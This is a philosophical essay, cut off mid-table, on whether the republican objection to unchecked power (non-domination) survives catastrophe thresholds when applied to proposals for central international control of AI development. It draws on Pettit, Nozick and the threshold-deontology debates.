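# Catastrophe thresholds and the non-domination objection to central control of AI

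## Non-domination, catastrophe clauses and proposals for central control of AI

Central control of AI means giving one body, or a very few, the power to permit, monitor or stop advanced AI development. Its supporters mostly want it because they fear that competition between many companies and states to develop the technology could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Some opponents doubt that a central body would prevent the catastrophe. Others object that nobody should hold unchecked power over other people, even if that power is used well.

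Many philosophers who believe in strict prohibitions, such as the one against torture, also believe that those prohibitions give way when keeping them would lead to disaster. If a prohibition on unchecked power works the same way, preventing extinction looks like the clearest possible case for lifting it. This threshold argument combines a theory of freedom, a view about when moral rules give way, and proposals for governing AI.

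### Freedom as non-domination

The fullest version of this complaint comes from republican political theory, which has nothing to do with the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces the tradition through Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century and the American founders. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have revived it. Its central idea is non-domination, which means that a person is free when nobody holds unchecked power over them. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices at will, even if they never do.

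Pettit (1996), quoted in *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025), gave three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, it can do so "with impunity and at will", and the interference would bear on choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit later shortened the impunity condition to "on an arbitrary basis".

Interference covers more than force. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit includes removing an option, attaching a penalty that makes it worse, and misleading someone about what it is. Accidentally spoiling someone's plan does not count as interference. In Hamilton's example, a passenger who takes the Metro seat that a stranger further down the line was hoping for does not dominate her.

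The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two accounts of what makes power "arbitrary". On the procedural account, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about reliably control it. On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit illustrates the democratic account with Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and orders him not to return it on less than a day's notice, however much she begs. Bob does not dominate her when he refuses, because he is following her own instructions. Arbitrary power can be predictable. A slave who has lived with his master for years can predict him well and is no freer for it. Discretionary power need not be arbitrary, since legislators can give an agency such as the Federal Reserve wide discretion without making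 it anyone's master, so long as it answers for how it pursues the goals they set.

The standard case of domination without interference is the slave of a kind master, who leaves his slaves alone although the law allows him to treat them as he pleases. Republicans consider these slaves unfree because whatever they do, they do by permission. On the view Isaiah Berlin made famous, people are free so far as nobody interferes with them. That view implies that these slaves have a good deal of freedom, more than the slaves of a cruel master, and that a slave could become freer by learning to stay on his master's good side. Republicans find this absurd. Pettit compares the slaves' situation to having a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them when he likes. Pettit sees the same structure in a marriage where law or custom gives the husband powers that his wife lacks, and in a job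 from which the employer may fire people at will.

The same point applies to governments. Suppose an empire leaves a colony almost entirely alone, and the colony then wins independence under a government that passes many more laws than the empire did. The colonists now face more interference, yet few would say they have lost political liberty. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that the power that could compel the lightly governed American colonists to pay one penny could also compel them to pay their last.

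The republican objection to putting great power in one body is outcome-independent, meaning that it does not rest on a prediction that the policy will turn out badly. A republican can accept supporters' forecast that the body will govern well, with a narrow mandate, decent staff and no reason to meddle, and still object, as the kind master shows. On Pettit's view, the remedy is to make the master "less of a master", either by curbing his power or by reducing other people's dependence on him. Improving his character would leave the relationship as it was.

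Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and Robert Goodin suggest that talk of domination is an obscure way of talking about how secure people are against interference, a criticism that goes back at least to William Paley in 1785. If so, domination adds no further objection once the likelihood of interference is settled, and a master who was certain never to interfere would take no freedom away. Pettit answers that people can be secure because their master is exceptionally kind, and still have a master. Both sides rely on intuition here, and I doubt that either can persuade the other.

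The dispute matters for AI, though. If Carter and Kramer are right, the worry about a central authority depends on how likely it is to abuse its power, and people can weigh that risk against the risk of extinction as they would any two risks. A theory of thresholds is needed only if Pettit is right and such an authority is still objectionable when everyone expects it not to abuse its power.

### Constraints and Nozick's footnote

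The argument so far has treated domination as a bad condition to be in. Whether one must also never impose it depends on whether non-domination is a goal or a constraint. Someone who treats it as a goal will dominate a few people if that reduces domination overall, while someone who treats it as a constraint will refuse to dominate anyone, even if more domination results.

A deontic constraint is a moral prohibition that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. The usual examples, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011), are prohibitions on lying, torture and killing the innocent. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick called them side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, that will burn and kill its way through part of a town unless someone punishes an innocent man for it. An official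 whose goal was to minimise violations of rights would punish the man. Nozick rejects this "utilitarianism of rights", arguing that no social being gains when one person suffers for the rest, because there are only separate people, and the innocent man has only one life.

In the last sentence of a long footnote on pages 29 and 30, which is mostly about the formal structure of moral theories, Nozick raises the question of whether side constraints are absolute or "may be violated in order to avoid catastrophic moral horror", and, if they may be, what the resulting theory would look like. He writes that this question "is one I hope largely to avoid". Later writers have focused on this sentence.

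Boaheng and Cooper, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, read the note as acknowledging a moral permission to violate rights in such circumstances. But Nozick only poses the question and declines to answer it, and his main text on the following page leans towards a strict answer. There he imagines a tool lent on condition that the borrower not use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a specified amount. He says the object is still a tool, even with regard to the restricted use. By the same reasoning, a person whose protection lapses above some level of benefit remains, above that level, a means to other people's ends. Nozick did not answer this objection, so anyone who adds a threshold to his theory has to.

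Nozick did allow a smaller exception to constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that his fourth chapter permits some crossings of a person's moral boundaries without consent, even when there is no catastrophe, provided that whoever crosses them pays due compensation. But compensation makes up for a loss of welfare, not for the wrong of using someone. A company barred from training a model could be paid for the lost business, but it is much harder to say what payment would make up for having a master.

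A catastrophe clause is a statement in a moral theory that its constraints may yield to avert catastrophe. Nozick's remark is the most famous example, although he leaves open whether constraints may yield. Absolutists reject such clauses and hold that some constraints may never be broken, whatever the consequences. Traditional Roman Catholic teaching takes this view of intentionally killing an innocent person. Threshold deontologists accept catastrophe clauses but disagree about whether one threshold serves for every constraint or graver wrongs need a higher one. It is also far from obvious that Nozick's footnote extends to domination, because he was writing about constraints on aggression, and a kind master can dominate people without ever using violence against them.

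### What central control would consist of

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for central control of all kinds of dangerous technology in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that at some level of technological development devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", a state of weak policing, weak global governance and many actors with very different motives. The threshold for devastation is well short of extinction. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on Bostrom's paper, it is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

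Bostrom discusses two powers that would stabilise such a world. Preventive policing is the capacity to stop individuals or small groups anywhere from carrying out a forbidden act. He illustrates its extreme form with an imagined "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers check the feed when software flags something suspicious. Global governance is the capacity to make states cooperate when each has a reason to defect.

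Bostrom's case for mass surveillance and global governance is conditional. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if there is a biological technology so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. The commenter also quotes him as saying that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional to the probability" that his hypothesis is true. In the passage reproduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, he suggests that it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as stronger oversight of biotechnology. His case for these measures therefore strengthens gradually as the danger becomes more likely, whereas a constraint with a threshold holds firm up to some point and only then gives way.

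Proposals specific to AI are narrower but in some respects go further. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world developing advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on its development by everyone else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

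Other schemes would let many developers build AI but require them to get permission. In "Governance of superintelligence" (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, suggested an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a set level of capability or computing power. Computing power appeals to regulators because training the largest models takes many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discusses licences for the most capable models and a supervisory authority with enforcement powers.

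A treaty to halt superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would go further still. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, track chips to verify the cap and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organised a shorter public statement the same year. Its signatories call for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement does not make public support a condition for starting the ban.

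The consortium would hold the technology itself, whereas a licensing body or treaty organisation would hold a veto over other people's work. A veto would meet Pettit's conditions for domination if nobody could check how its holder used it. The reach of the veto would depend on how expensive dangerous AI is to build. As long as that requires a building full of chips, inspectors can leave most people alone. If a small group could build it on ordinary hardware, an effective ban would start to resemble Bostrom's preventive policing.

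### The example authority

An invented case is more useful here than a real draft, because drafts change and each has provisions that could distract from the moral question. The example authority is an international body that alone may license, inspect and shut down large AI training. The people it governs cannot remove it, and it judges for itself which training runs are too dangerous. The example includes this discretion because a body that only applied published rules, under effective checks, might pass the procedural test for non-arbitrary power. A real treaty body would probably be less harsh, since it would answer in some fashion to its member governments.

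The example authority's monopoly does not by itself make it a master. Nozick describes a state as claiming the sole right to decide who may use force and to punish those who use it without permission, and he still defends a minimal state. Pettit also wants a state strong enough to protect people from one another. He concedes that any such state will probably be strong enough to dominate them, so he proposes dividing and checking its power. The people under the example authority lack these divisions and checks.

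A defender could still say that the authority takes away nothing that anyone is entitled to. Pettit wants a society to protect only liberties that everybody can exercise at the same time, and the liberty to train a system that might kill everyone fails that test. This is a good defence of a ban on dangerous training but a weaker defence of the authority, which decides what counts as dangerous and so has the same power over harmless projects and everyone who would have used their results. Pettit considers people free if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and a laboratory head who needs the authority's approval for every large project has good reason for both.

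Domination also exists without a central authority. Hamilton argues that the companies behind social media and advertising algorithms already hold unaccountable power over their users, and that national governments struggle to hold these companies to account because they operate across borders. A republican who accepts this may well want international regulation of AI, and object only to a regulator that nobody can check.

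The authority's supporters mainly claim that it would make extinction less likely. A policy's risk reduction is the probability of extinction without the policy minus the probability with it. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of extinction were 10 percent without the authority and 4 percent with it, the risk reduction would be six percentage points. The supporters don't need to promise that the authority will be kind, because their argument is that more people will be alive. If they are right, does the objection to unchecked power still hold, or does it give way when the alternative is bad enough, as many philosophers believe even the prohibition on killing the innocent does?

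## How a threshold makes a moral constraint give way

Philosophers who study when moral constraints give way usually use examples in which everybody knows that the disaster will happen if officials obey the constraint and will not happen if they break it. Real officials rarely know this, but the assumption isolates the question of whether a large enough harm can override a constraint at all, and if so by what rule.

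### Absolutism and the hijacked aircraft

Absolutists think that no harm is large enough to justify violating a moral constraint. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "do justice though the world perish", in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). In his milder German rendering, only the world's rogues perish, and he adds that the world will not end for having fewer bad people in it. Later writers have taken the Latin literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontological ethics, by the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, uses it to introduce the view that conformity to moral norms has "absolute force and not merely great weight". On this view, a norm holds however much harm would follow from obeying it, whereas enough harm could outweigh a norm that merely had great weight.

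Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came close to this view in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, which struck down section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act. That section allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that somebody meant to use as a weapon against people's lives. The court relied partly on the division of powers, because the constitution did not let the federal government use specifically military weapons against disasters of this kind. But it also held that shooting down a plane with innocent people aboard violates their right to life and their dignity, because the state would be killing them to save others and so treating them as mere objects.

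The judges rejected the usual arguments for an exception. They called the idea that passengers consent to this by boarding a plane an "entirely preposterous fiction". They held that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, so it made no difference that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. They refused to regard captives as part of the weapon. The state does have a duty to protect the people on the ground, but the judges held that it may only do so by constitutional means. The number of people on the ground plays no part in this reasoning, so the state may not authorise shooting down the plane even if that would shorten the passengers' lives by only a few minutes and save everybody below.

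Still, the judgment does not go as far as Kant's maxim. Some lawyers had argued that individuals must, if necessary, give their lives when nothing else will protect the community from attacks aimed at its destruction. The judges declined to decide whether the constitution contains such a duty, because the Act dealt with crimes that did not threaten the state's existence. They therefore left open the case that a catastrophe clause covers. They also relied partly on the fact that officials on the ground seldom know what is happening aboard, and found deliberate killing inconceivable "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" suggests that they would have objected even without the uncertainty, but they did not have to rule on that.

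The judges reasoned differently about a plane carrying only the attackers. They asked whether shooting it down would be suitable, necessary and proportionate, and concluded that saving lives could justify it, since the attackers had created the danger and could end it at any time by giving up. They weighed the attackers' right to life against other lives but refused to weigh the passengers' dignity against anything. An absolutist can make the view much easier to accept by drawing the absolute constraint narrowly in this way. The ruling limits what a legislature may permit in advance, and it leaves open how the criminal law should treat an official who gave the order to shoot without legal authority.

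Many people who believe in moral constraints find absolutism too hard to accept. Alexander and Moore give the stock example of a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless someone tortures one innocent person. Elizabeth Anscombe held that a truly moral person would not even consider the torture. Bernard Williams held that such situations lie beyond morality and that people in them simply act. Alexander and Moore regard both answers as evasive, and they seem right, since whoever is in charge still needs to know whether to order the torture.

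### Rules for giving way

Threshold deontologists keep the constraint and add a condition for breaking it. Let B be the number of deaths that breaking the constraint would prevent and H the number it would cause.

The simplest condition is a fixed threshold, T: officials may break the constraint only if B > T. Above T, as Alexander and Moore describe the view, consequentialism applies, which is the theory that the right act is whichever has the best results. Officials therefore also need B > H, or they would be killing more people than they save. Proposals for T vary widely. Thomas Nagel suggested fifty deaths as the point at which the prohibition on murder gives way. Moore sets the threshold for torturing an innocent person so high that he thinks almost no decision a real interrogator faces will reach it. The problem with a fixed threshold is that the same T applies to every constraint.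 If T is 1,000 deaths, officials may not even lie to save 900 people.

A sliding-scale threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. In its simplest form, officials may break the constraint only if B > m × H, where m is some large multiple. Samantha Brennan illustrates the intuition by noting that much less must be at stake to justify punching someone in the nose than to justify killing them. Strictly speaking, H should measure the wrong and not the harm. A voyeur who is never caught may do his victim no harm that she notices, and if H were zero for him, the smallest benefit would justify what he does. Counting deaths works for killing because the number of deaths is a fair measure of how serious the killing is.

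In *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), the legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina express constraints as threshold functions so that economists can use them to assess laws. Each function sets how far an act's benefits must exceed its costs before the act becomes permissible. The margin can be a constant (K), a multiple of the harm (m × H), or both, as in B > K + m × H. The constant keeps small gains from justifying even minor breaches, and the multiple raises the threshold for more serious acts.

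A threshold function must also specify which harms count towards B. Brennan requires that each person who benefits have some minimum at stake, and that at least one of them have as much at stake as the victim. On her view, no number of prevented headaches could justify a murder. Cook (2017) defends thresholds in the master's thesis *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, but objects that these requirements have strange effects. Suppose that officials can save a million people's thumbs only by removing one person's arm. Under Brennan's rule, the thumbs cannot justify the removal, but if it would also save another person's arm, the thumbs count towards B.

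Cook also replaces the single threshold with a range. Below the range officials must keep the constraint, within it they may keep it or break it, and above it they must break it. In his example, murdering one person becomes permissible when it saves fifty and obligatory when it saves more than a hundred. He thinks this fits the way people's confidence fades and then returns as the number of people saved grows.

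An example adapted from Anthony Ellis's *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992) shows how much these rules differ. Terrorists hold 5,000 hostages and will kill them all unless officials kill 60 innocent people. Everyone is certain that the terrorists will keep their word either way. The values of T, K and m below are invented, but the range applies Cook's numbers to each of the 60 victims.

| Rule | Condition for killing | Hostages who must be at stake to justify killing 60 | Verdict with 5,000 hostages |
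|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | None | No number is enough | Refuse |
| Fixed threshold | B > 1,000 | More than 1,000 | Kill |
| Sliding scale | B > 100 × H | More than 6,000 | Refuse |
| Threshold function | B > 1,000 + 50 × H | More than 4,000 | Kill |
| Cook's range | Permitted from 50 × H, required above 100 × H | 3,000 to permit it, more than 6,000 to require it | Either |
| Plain consequentialism | B > H | More than 60 | Kill |

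Two threshold deontologists could therefore give opposite orders. With one innocent victim instead of 60, every rule except absolutism would favour the killing. So the choice between a fixed threshold and a sliding scale matters most when the act that averts the disaster wrongs many people.

A constant multiple also causes problems at large scales. If m is 100, killing 100 million people would be justified only if it saved more than 10 billion. That is more people than are alive, so saving living people could never justify it, and the sliding scale becomes absolutist about very large wrongs. A multiple that shrinks as the numbers grow avoids this result, but it adds parameters that somebody must choose, and each one gives people who have already decided on an answer another way to reach it.

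### Why this number and not another

The best-known objection to thresholds is that any number is arbitrary. Moore had declared himself a threshold deontologist, and Alexander attacked the position in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). In their joint encyclopedia entry, Alexander and Moore ask why the threshold for torturing an innocent person should be 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000.

Ellis states the complaint most carefully. He imagines a series of cases in which someone murders one person to save one (Act 1), one person to save two (Act 2), and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so at some number the murder must change from wrong to right. Nobody can give a good reason for picking one number over its neighbours, but whether a murder is right or wrong cannot be arbitrary. These claims cannot all be true.

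Ellis traces the problem to the kinds of reason involved. For a deontologist, murder is wrong because of what it is, not because it fails to promote some goal. Concern for the hostages does have a goal, which is to reduce harm, so Ellis sees no common measure for comparing the two. He contrasts this with the case of a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart patient to hospital. People disagree about how ill the patient must be, but they know what kind of consideration would settle it, because speed limits and the dash to hospital both serve to protect life and limb.

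Cook's range does away with the single point at which murder turns from wrong to right, but Ellis had already rejected this move. Red has no exact point where it becomes orange, but people agree roughly where the change occurs, and that is enough for a question about colour words. In the murder series, he argues, saying that the change happens somewhere between 50 and 60 is as arbitrary as saying that it happens at 57. Nozick would not have wanted a gradual change either. He later wrote, in a remark Ellis quotes, that he "did not imagine the transition as smooth".

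Moore answers Alexander in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a collection edited by Heidi Hurd. He starts with ordinary cases, well below the threshold. Deontologists already believe that the duty not to kill one person defeats the good of saving two, and they need to explain why. Moore's explanation is that the more stringent obligation prevails. If so, above the threshold the duty not to kill can lose to an even more stringent obligation to avert disaster. The same principle applies at every level of harm, so the threshold is not an ad hoc exception added to avoid embarrassing examples.

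That is a good reply to the charge that thresholds are foreign to deontology, but it does not give a number for the threshold. Moore himself says that stringency needs a definition that does not beg the question. Ellis would add that comparing the stringency of the two obligations assumes they share a common measure, which he denies.

Cook's solution is for researchers to ask people about many hypothetical cases and average the answers. He says threshold deontology exists to give structure to common-sense moral judgements, so those judgements fix where its thresholds lie. The range would begin where people on average become unsure and end where they become sure again. Cook allows that thresholds may differ between cultures.

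Ellis had already objected that people must be able to criticise their own group's morality at the deepest level, so agreement cannot settle a moral question as it settles the use of colour words. If everyone agreed on fifty and nobody could say why, their agreement would be a mystery and not a justification. Alexander likewise wrote that if almost everyone's intuition picked out 56, he would still want a deeper explanation of why that intuition should decide the matter. Cook replies that people can revise their judgements by arguing about them, and that a theory designed to systematise common sense can take common sense for granted.

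His reply will satisfy someone who shares Cook's view that a group's values supply the content of morality, but anyone who thinks a whole society could be wrong about torture has no reason to accept it. Cook also excludes from the average people who would never break a constraint and people who would break it whenever the results were better, on the ground that neither group shares common sense, so the poll could not show that a threshold exists. Thresholds that differ between cultures are also of little use for a danger that faces every culture at once.

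So nobody has explained why the threshold lies where it does. How much this damages the view is less clear. A person can be sure that it is wrong to murder one person to save two and right to murder one to save ten million, without knowing where the change occurs. Ellis grants the first and last cases in his series only for the sake of argument, but he does not abandon the middle ground. He says its appeal may be more certain than either rival theory.

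Ellis gives up the idea that some acts are wrong by their very nature. He proposes treating moral requirements like laws, which have purposes. A law's purpose sets a reasonable range, as with a speed limit or an age of consent, and legislators pick a point within it. Their choice is harmlessly arbitrary. Ellis admits that this is only the hint of a theory. It creates a problem for anyone who wants an objection to power that doesn't depend on outcomes, since a prohibition that exists to serve a purpose is open to question whenever breaking it would serve that purpose better.

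### One life short

A sharp threshold also tempts people to manipulate the numbers. Suppose the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 1,000 lives, and a terrorist has hidden 999 hostages beside a bomb. The police hold his innocent mother, and he will reveal the location if they torture her. They may not torture her, because only 999 lives are at stake. But they know roughly where the bomb is, so they lure a man in a wheelchair close to it. Now that 1,000 people are in mortal danger, the police may torture the mother. They do, and everyone near the bomb survives. Alexander devised this case with 99 hostages and a threshold of 100. He adds that the man was already close enough to the bomb to risk injury, so the police have probably made him better off by luring him nearer.

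Cook answers that luring the man was wrong because the police used him as a means to getting permission to use someone else. He also notes that luring him did not save a thousand lives, since without it 999 people would have died and the man might have been hurt. This second point can be taken further than Cook takes it. If B is the harm that the whole plan prevents, compared with the police doing nothing, then the man's life does not count towards it, because he would not have died without the plan. B is then 999 deaths and a possible injury, so the plan fails the test. Counting this way rules out the manoeuvre without any special rule against luring people.

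The manoeuvre still has an awkward result. Once the man is beside the bomb, he really is in danger. An officer who arrives then, knowing nothing of the trick, finds 1,000 people who will die unless someone tortures the mother, and the threshold permits the officer to torture her. An earlier wrong has made a later torture permissible. But earlier wrongs can make later acts permissible in ordinary morality too. If a man sets fire to a house, a neighbour may break the windows to rescue the people inside.

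In a harder case from Alexander, 1,000 hostages are hidden in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture the terrorist's mother, and the terrorist reveals where one hostage is. Only 999 people are still at risk, which is below the threshold, so it seems that the police must stop. They would then have tortured an innocent woman to save one life, which the threshold is meant to prevent. Cook replies that they should carry on, because the prospect of saving all 1,000 justifies the torture from beginning to end. If the terrorist were going to talk only until half the hostages were safe, the torture would never have been permissible. This reply works when the outcomes are certain. It also shows that a threshold must apply to a whole course of action, and that someone has to decide at the start where that course begins and ends.

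In the last of these puzzles, 1,000 lives are at stake, which is enough to justify torturing one person. The police, unsure whether torturing one person will work, torture both the terrorist's innocent brother and his innocent sister. They were permitted to torture one of them, so whose rights did they violate? Cook says that neither sibling has a special complaint, because the wrong of breaking a constraint is impersonal. This is his weakest reply. Alexander and Moore find deontology attractive partly because it explains why particular victims have standing to complain, and Cook himself thinks that officials who justifiably torture someone should apologise to that person. A simpler answer is that torturing two people required twice as much at stake, so the police carried out a single plan that fell short of its threshold and wronged both siblings.

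### Consequentialism with weights

The sliding scale handles that case well, but it is open to the objection that it is no longer deontology. Alexander and Moore, citing a 1982 paper by the economist Amartya Sen, suggest that the sliding scale may always give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that attaches extra weight to what the agent does.

Suppose each death that an official fails to prevent counts as a loss of 1, and each death that she causes counts as a loss of m. If she kills H people to save B, her loss is m × H. If she refuses, her loss is B. Killing gives the smaller loss exactly when B > m × H, which is the sliding-scale rule. The apparent constraint against killing is therefore only a large weight on the deaths she causes.

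Part of the reply is that this is an unusual form of consequentialism, because the aim depends on who is acting, whereas ordinary consequentialism gives everyone the same aim. If m is 100 and Ann could prevent five murders by committing one, the murder she would commit counts as 100 and the others count as five in total, so she refuses. A bystander who counts all six equally would prefer that she commit it. This difference between Ann's aim and the bystander's preserves the constraint.

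The equivalence also needs more adjustment than the short derivation suggests. If Ann could prevent herself from committing five murders next year by committing one today, the weighted totals are 100 against 500, so she should kill today. Many deontologists think she still should not. To match their verdict, the weights would have to favour today's acts over next year's. A defender of the equivalence can always make such adjustments, but the resulting "consequentialism" is then just whatever weights reproduce the constraint, and deontologists seem to have little reason to mind the label. Saul Smilansky makes a related complaint about naming, though the name matters little. He thinks that people who mix constraints with concern for consequences are pluralists and should say so. Cook replies that a view on which a constraint outweighs fifty deaths is hardly an even mixture.

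Alexander has a more serious complaint, which has the same source as Nozick's comparison with a tool lent on conditions. Threshold deontologists believe that people are not resources for others, but that they become so when the numbers reach some level. Cook answers that the act remains wrong in one respect even when it is right overall, so officials still owe the victim regret and perhaps reparation, which philosophers often call the moral residue. This residue does distinguish the view from plain consequentialism, on which a justified killing leaves nobody with a grievance. But the plan worked only because the victim died, and no apology changes the fact that officials used her. Defenders of thresholds would do better to accept this, and to say that people may use one another in the worst cases, than to look for wording that avoids it.

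### Reasoning past the threshold

Alexander and Moore point out that it is unclear how officials should reason once the harm exceeds the threshold. The options they list are calculating on plain consequentialist grounds, weighting the agent's own acts, or "something else". A natural candidate for "something else" is to commit only the least serious wrong that brings the harm back below the threshold.

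The accounts have different implications once officials have several ways to act. Suppose the fixed threshold is 1,000 deaths and the terrorists with 5,000 hostages now offer officials three options. If officials kill one innocent person, the terrorists will release 4,100 hostages and kill the other 900. If officials kill three, the terrorists will release 4,500 and kill 500. If officials kill 400, the terrorists will release everyone.

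| Option | Hostages who die | Total deaths | Loss if each person whom officials kill counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill nobody | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Kill 1 | 900 | 901 | 1,000 |
| Kill 3 | 500 | 503 | 800 |
| Kill 400 | 0 | 400 | 40,000 |

Plain maximising means minimising total deaths, so officials should kill 400 people. This seems alarming because, compared with killing three, it means killing 397 more people to save 500, which the constraint would forbid if officials faced only that choice. On this account, once the danger passes the threshold, everyone loses the constraint's protection, not just the people whose deaths are needed to avert the disaster.

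Weighted maximising favours killing three. Each additional killing has to save at least a hundred others. The second and third together save 400, while the next 397 save fewer than two each. The sliding-scale view has no separate problem about what to do past the threshold, because it applies the same test to every further victim. The feature that gives the view this considerable advantage also exposes it to Sen's charge.

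Removing only the excess means killing one person. That leaves 900 hostages to die, which is below the threshold, so the constraint applies again. This account weakens the constraint least, but it revives Alexander's complaint about the mother. The 900 helped to bring the total over the threshold, and then officials abandon them, although killing two more people would save 400. Alexander compares them to the water at the bottom of a dam, which lifts the water above it over the top but stays behind. Cook answers the case of the mother by saying that the police should continue until every hostage is safe, which is inconsistent with removing only the excess.

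All three have awkward results, but killing 400 seems by far the hardest to defend for anyone who accepted the constraint in the first place. If the threat of extinction would lift the objection to the example authority's power, a plain maximiser could then give it any further power that did more good than harm. A weighted maximiser would require a separate and much larger justification for each addition. Someone who allows only the removal of the excess would stop adding powers once the danger fell below the threshold, even if more control would make people safer still.

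## Whether a ban on domination can have a threshold

Philosophers worked out thresholds for acts such as killing and torture, which happen and then end, but domination is a continuing relationship. Officials who torture someone to find a bomb break a constraint once and can then obey it again. If officials set up the example authority, they would keep breaking the constraint against domination for as long as the authority kept its power, even if it never closed a laboratory.

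Domination also differs in who is harmed and who benefits. In the hostage cases, officials kill an innocent person who is not among the people they save, and Nozick's defence of constraints relies on that. The example authority would dominate roughly the same people it protects. Each of them would be more likely to survive, so a supporter could deny that the policy sacrifices anyone for anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick worried about a gap of this kind in his own argument, since a ban on sacrificing one person for others does not stop people from interfering with someone for that person's own good. Republicans avoid this gap because they hold that someone who can override your choices whenever they think it would be good for you still dominates you. The benefits would be uneven in any case. A ninety-year-old would gain little from preventing a catastrophe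 thirty years away, but she would live under the authority for the rest of her life.

Whether the threshold rules carry over therefore depends on what the ban on domination protects.

### A status that nobody may trade

Some deontologists think that a constraint expresses a status all people share, and that this status is lesser if it lapses when enough is at stake. Nozick argues this way about killing. Suppose someone can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick explains that if this killing is permissible, nobody is inviolable. Even the three people saved could permissibly be killed to save a larger number.

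The argument fits domination well, because republicans already care about what others could do to a person as well as what they actually do. If the ban on domination has a threshold, then others may impose a master on anyone, even in the best-governed country, once the danger is great enough. Everyone's position then sounds a little like that of a kind master's slave, who can do as he likes only while his master's good mood lasts.

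The resemblance is incomplete, though, because the slave's choices depend on another person's will, while a freedom that lapses when an asteroid approaches need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) points out that bad weather and disease make people vulnerable but dominate them only metaphorically, because domination is always a complaint against other people. A threshold would make everyone's freedom depend on someone's will only if a person or group could declare, at their own discretion, that the danger was great enough.

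People who refuse to trade the status can add that many rebels have risked death to be rid of a master, and that later generations admire them for it. But a war of independence leaves survivors to enjoy it. If extinction were certain without the example authority, refusing it would leave nobody with the status they wanted to honour. The refusers would also be choosing death for people who would rather live under an authority they hate, and for children too young to choose.

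The refusal is especially hard to defend for someone who accepts thresholds elsewhere. Torture seems a far worse wrong to its victim than living under a regulator that may never interfere with them. Anyone who would permit the torture of one innocent person to save a million, but would not accept central control of AI to save everybody, has to explain why the rule against the lesser wrong is stricter. They could answer that central control wrongs billions of people at once, or that it may never end. Both answers appeal to the amount of domination, which suggests that the amount matters.

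### How much domination

Pettit treats domination both ways. According to Beaumont's *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, he describes being a free person as all or nothing, but he also uses a version of freedom that comes in degrees. Accounts of the free person can then differ over how much of it someone needs to count as free.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that any domination reduces a person's freedom to some extent. It becomes clearly objectionable when it affects a person's basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. People do not need complete protection to be able to look others in the eye. Pettit allows that they may need none against trivial penalties, and that social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain the rich and powerful.

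The degree of domination depends heavily on checks. Pettit imagines a local council that hires life-savers for its beach and gives them plans for particular emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp in deep water. The life-savers would dominate the beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Inspectors who may halt a training run only when it exceeds a published amount of computing power are like the life-savers with set plans, whereas the example authority, which judges for itself what is too dangerous, is like life-savers who can order anyone out of the water.

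The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose views Pettit discusses at length, offers some further measures. Kolodny thinks that the real evil is being another person's inferior, and that an inequality of power is less objectionable when it is occasional, limited to certain contexts or easy to escape. He also thinks that an individual cannot be the inferior of a collective body, so on his view the example authority's director might subordinate people but the authority itself could not. Pettit does not exempt collective bodies. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, he includes international agencies, along with states and multinational companies, among the bodies that should not dominate a people.

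Three invented policies show how far apart the degrees can be.

| Policy | Who is under the power | Choices at stake | Checks | Duration |
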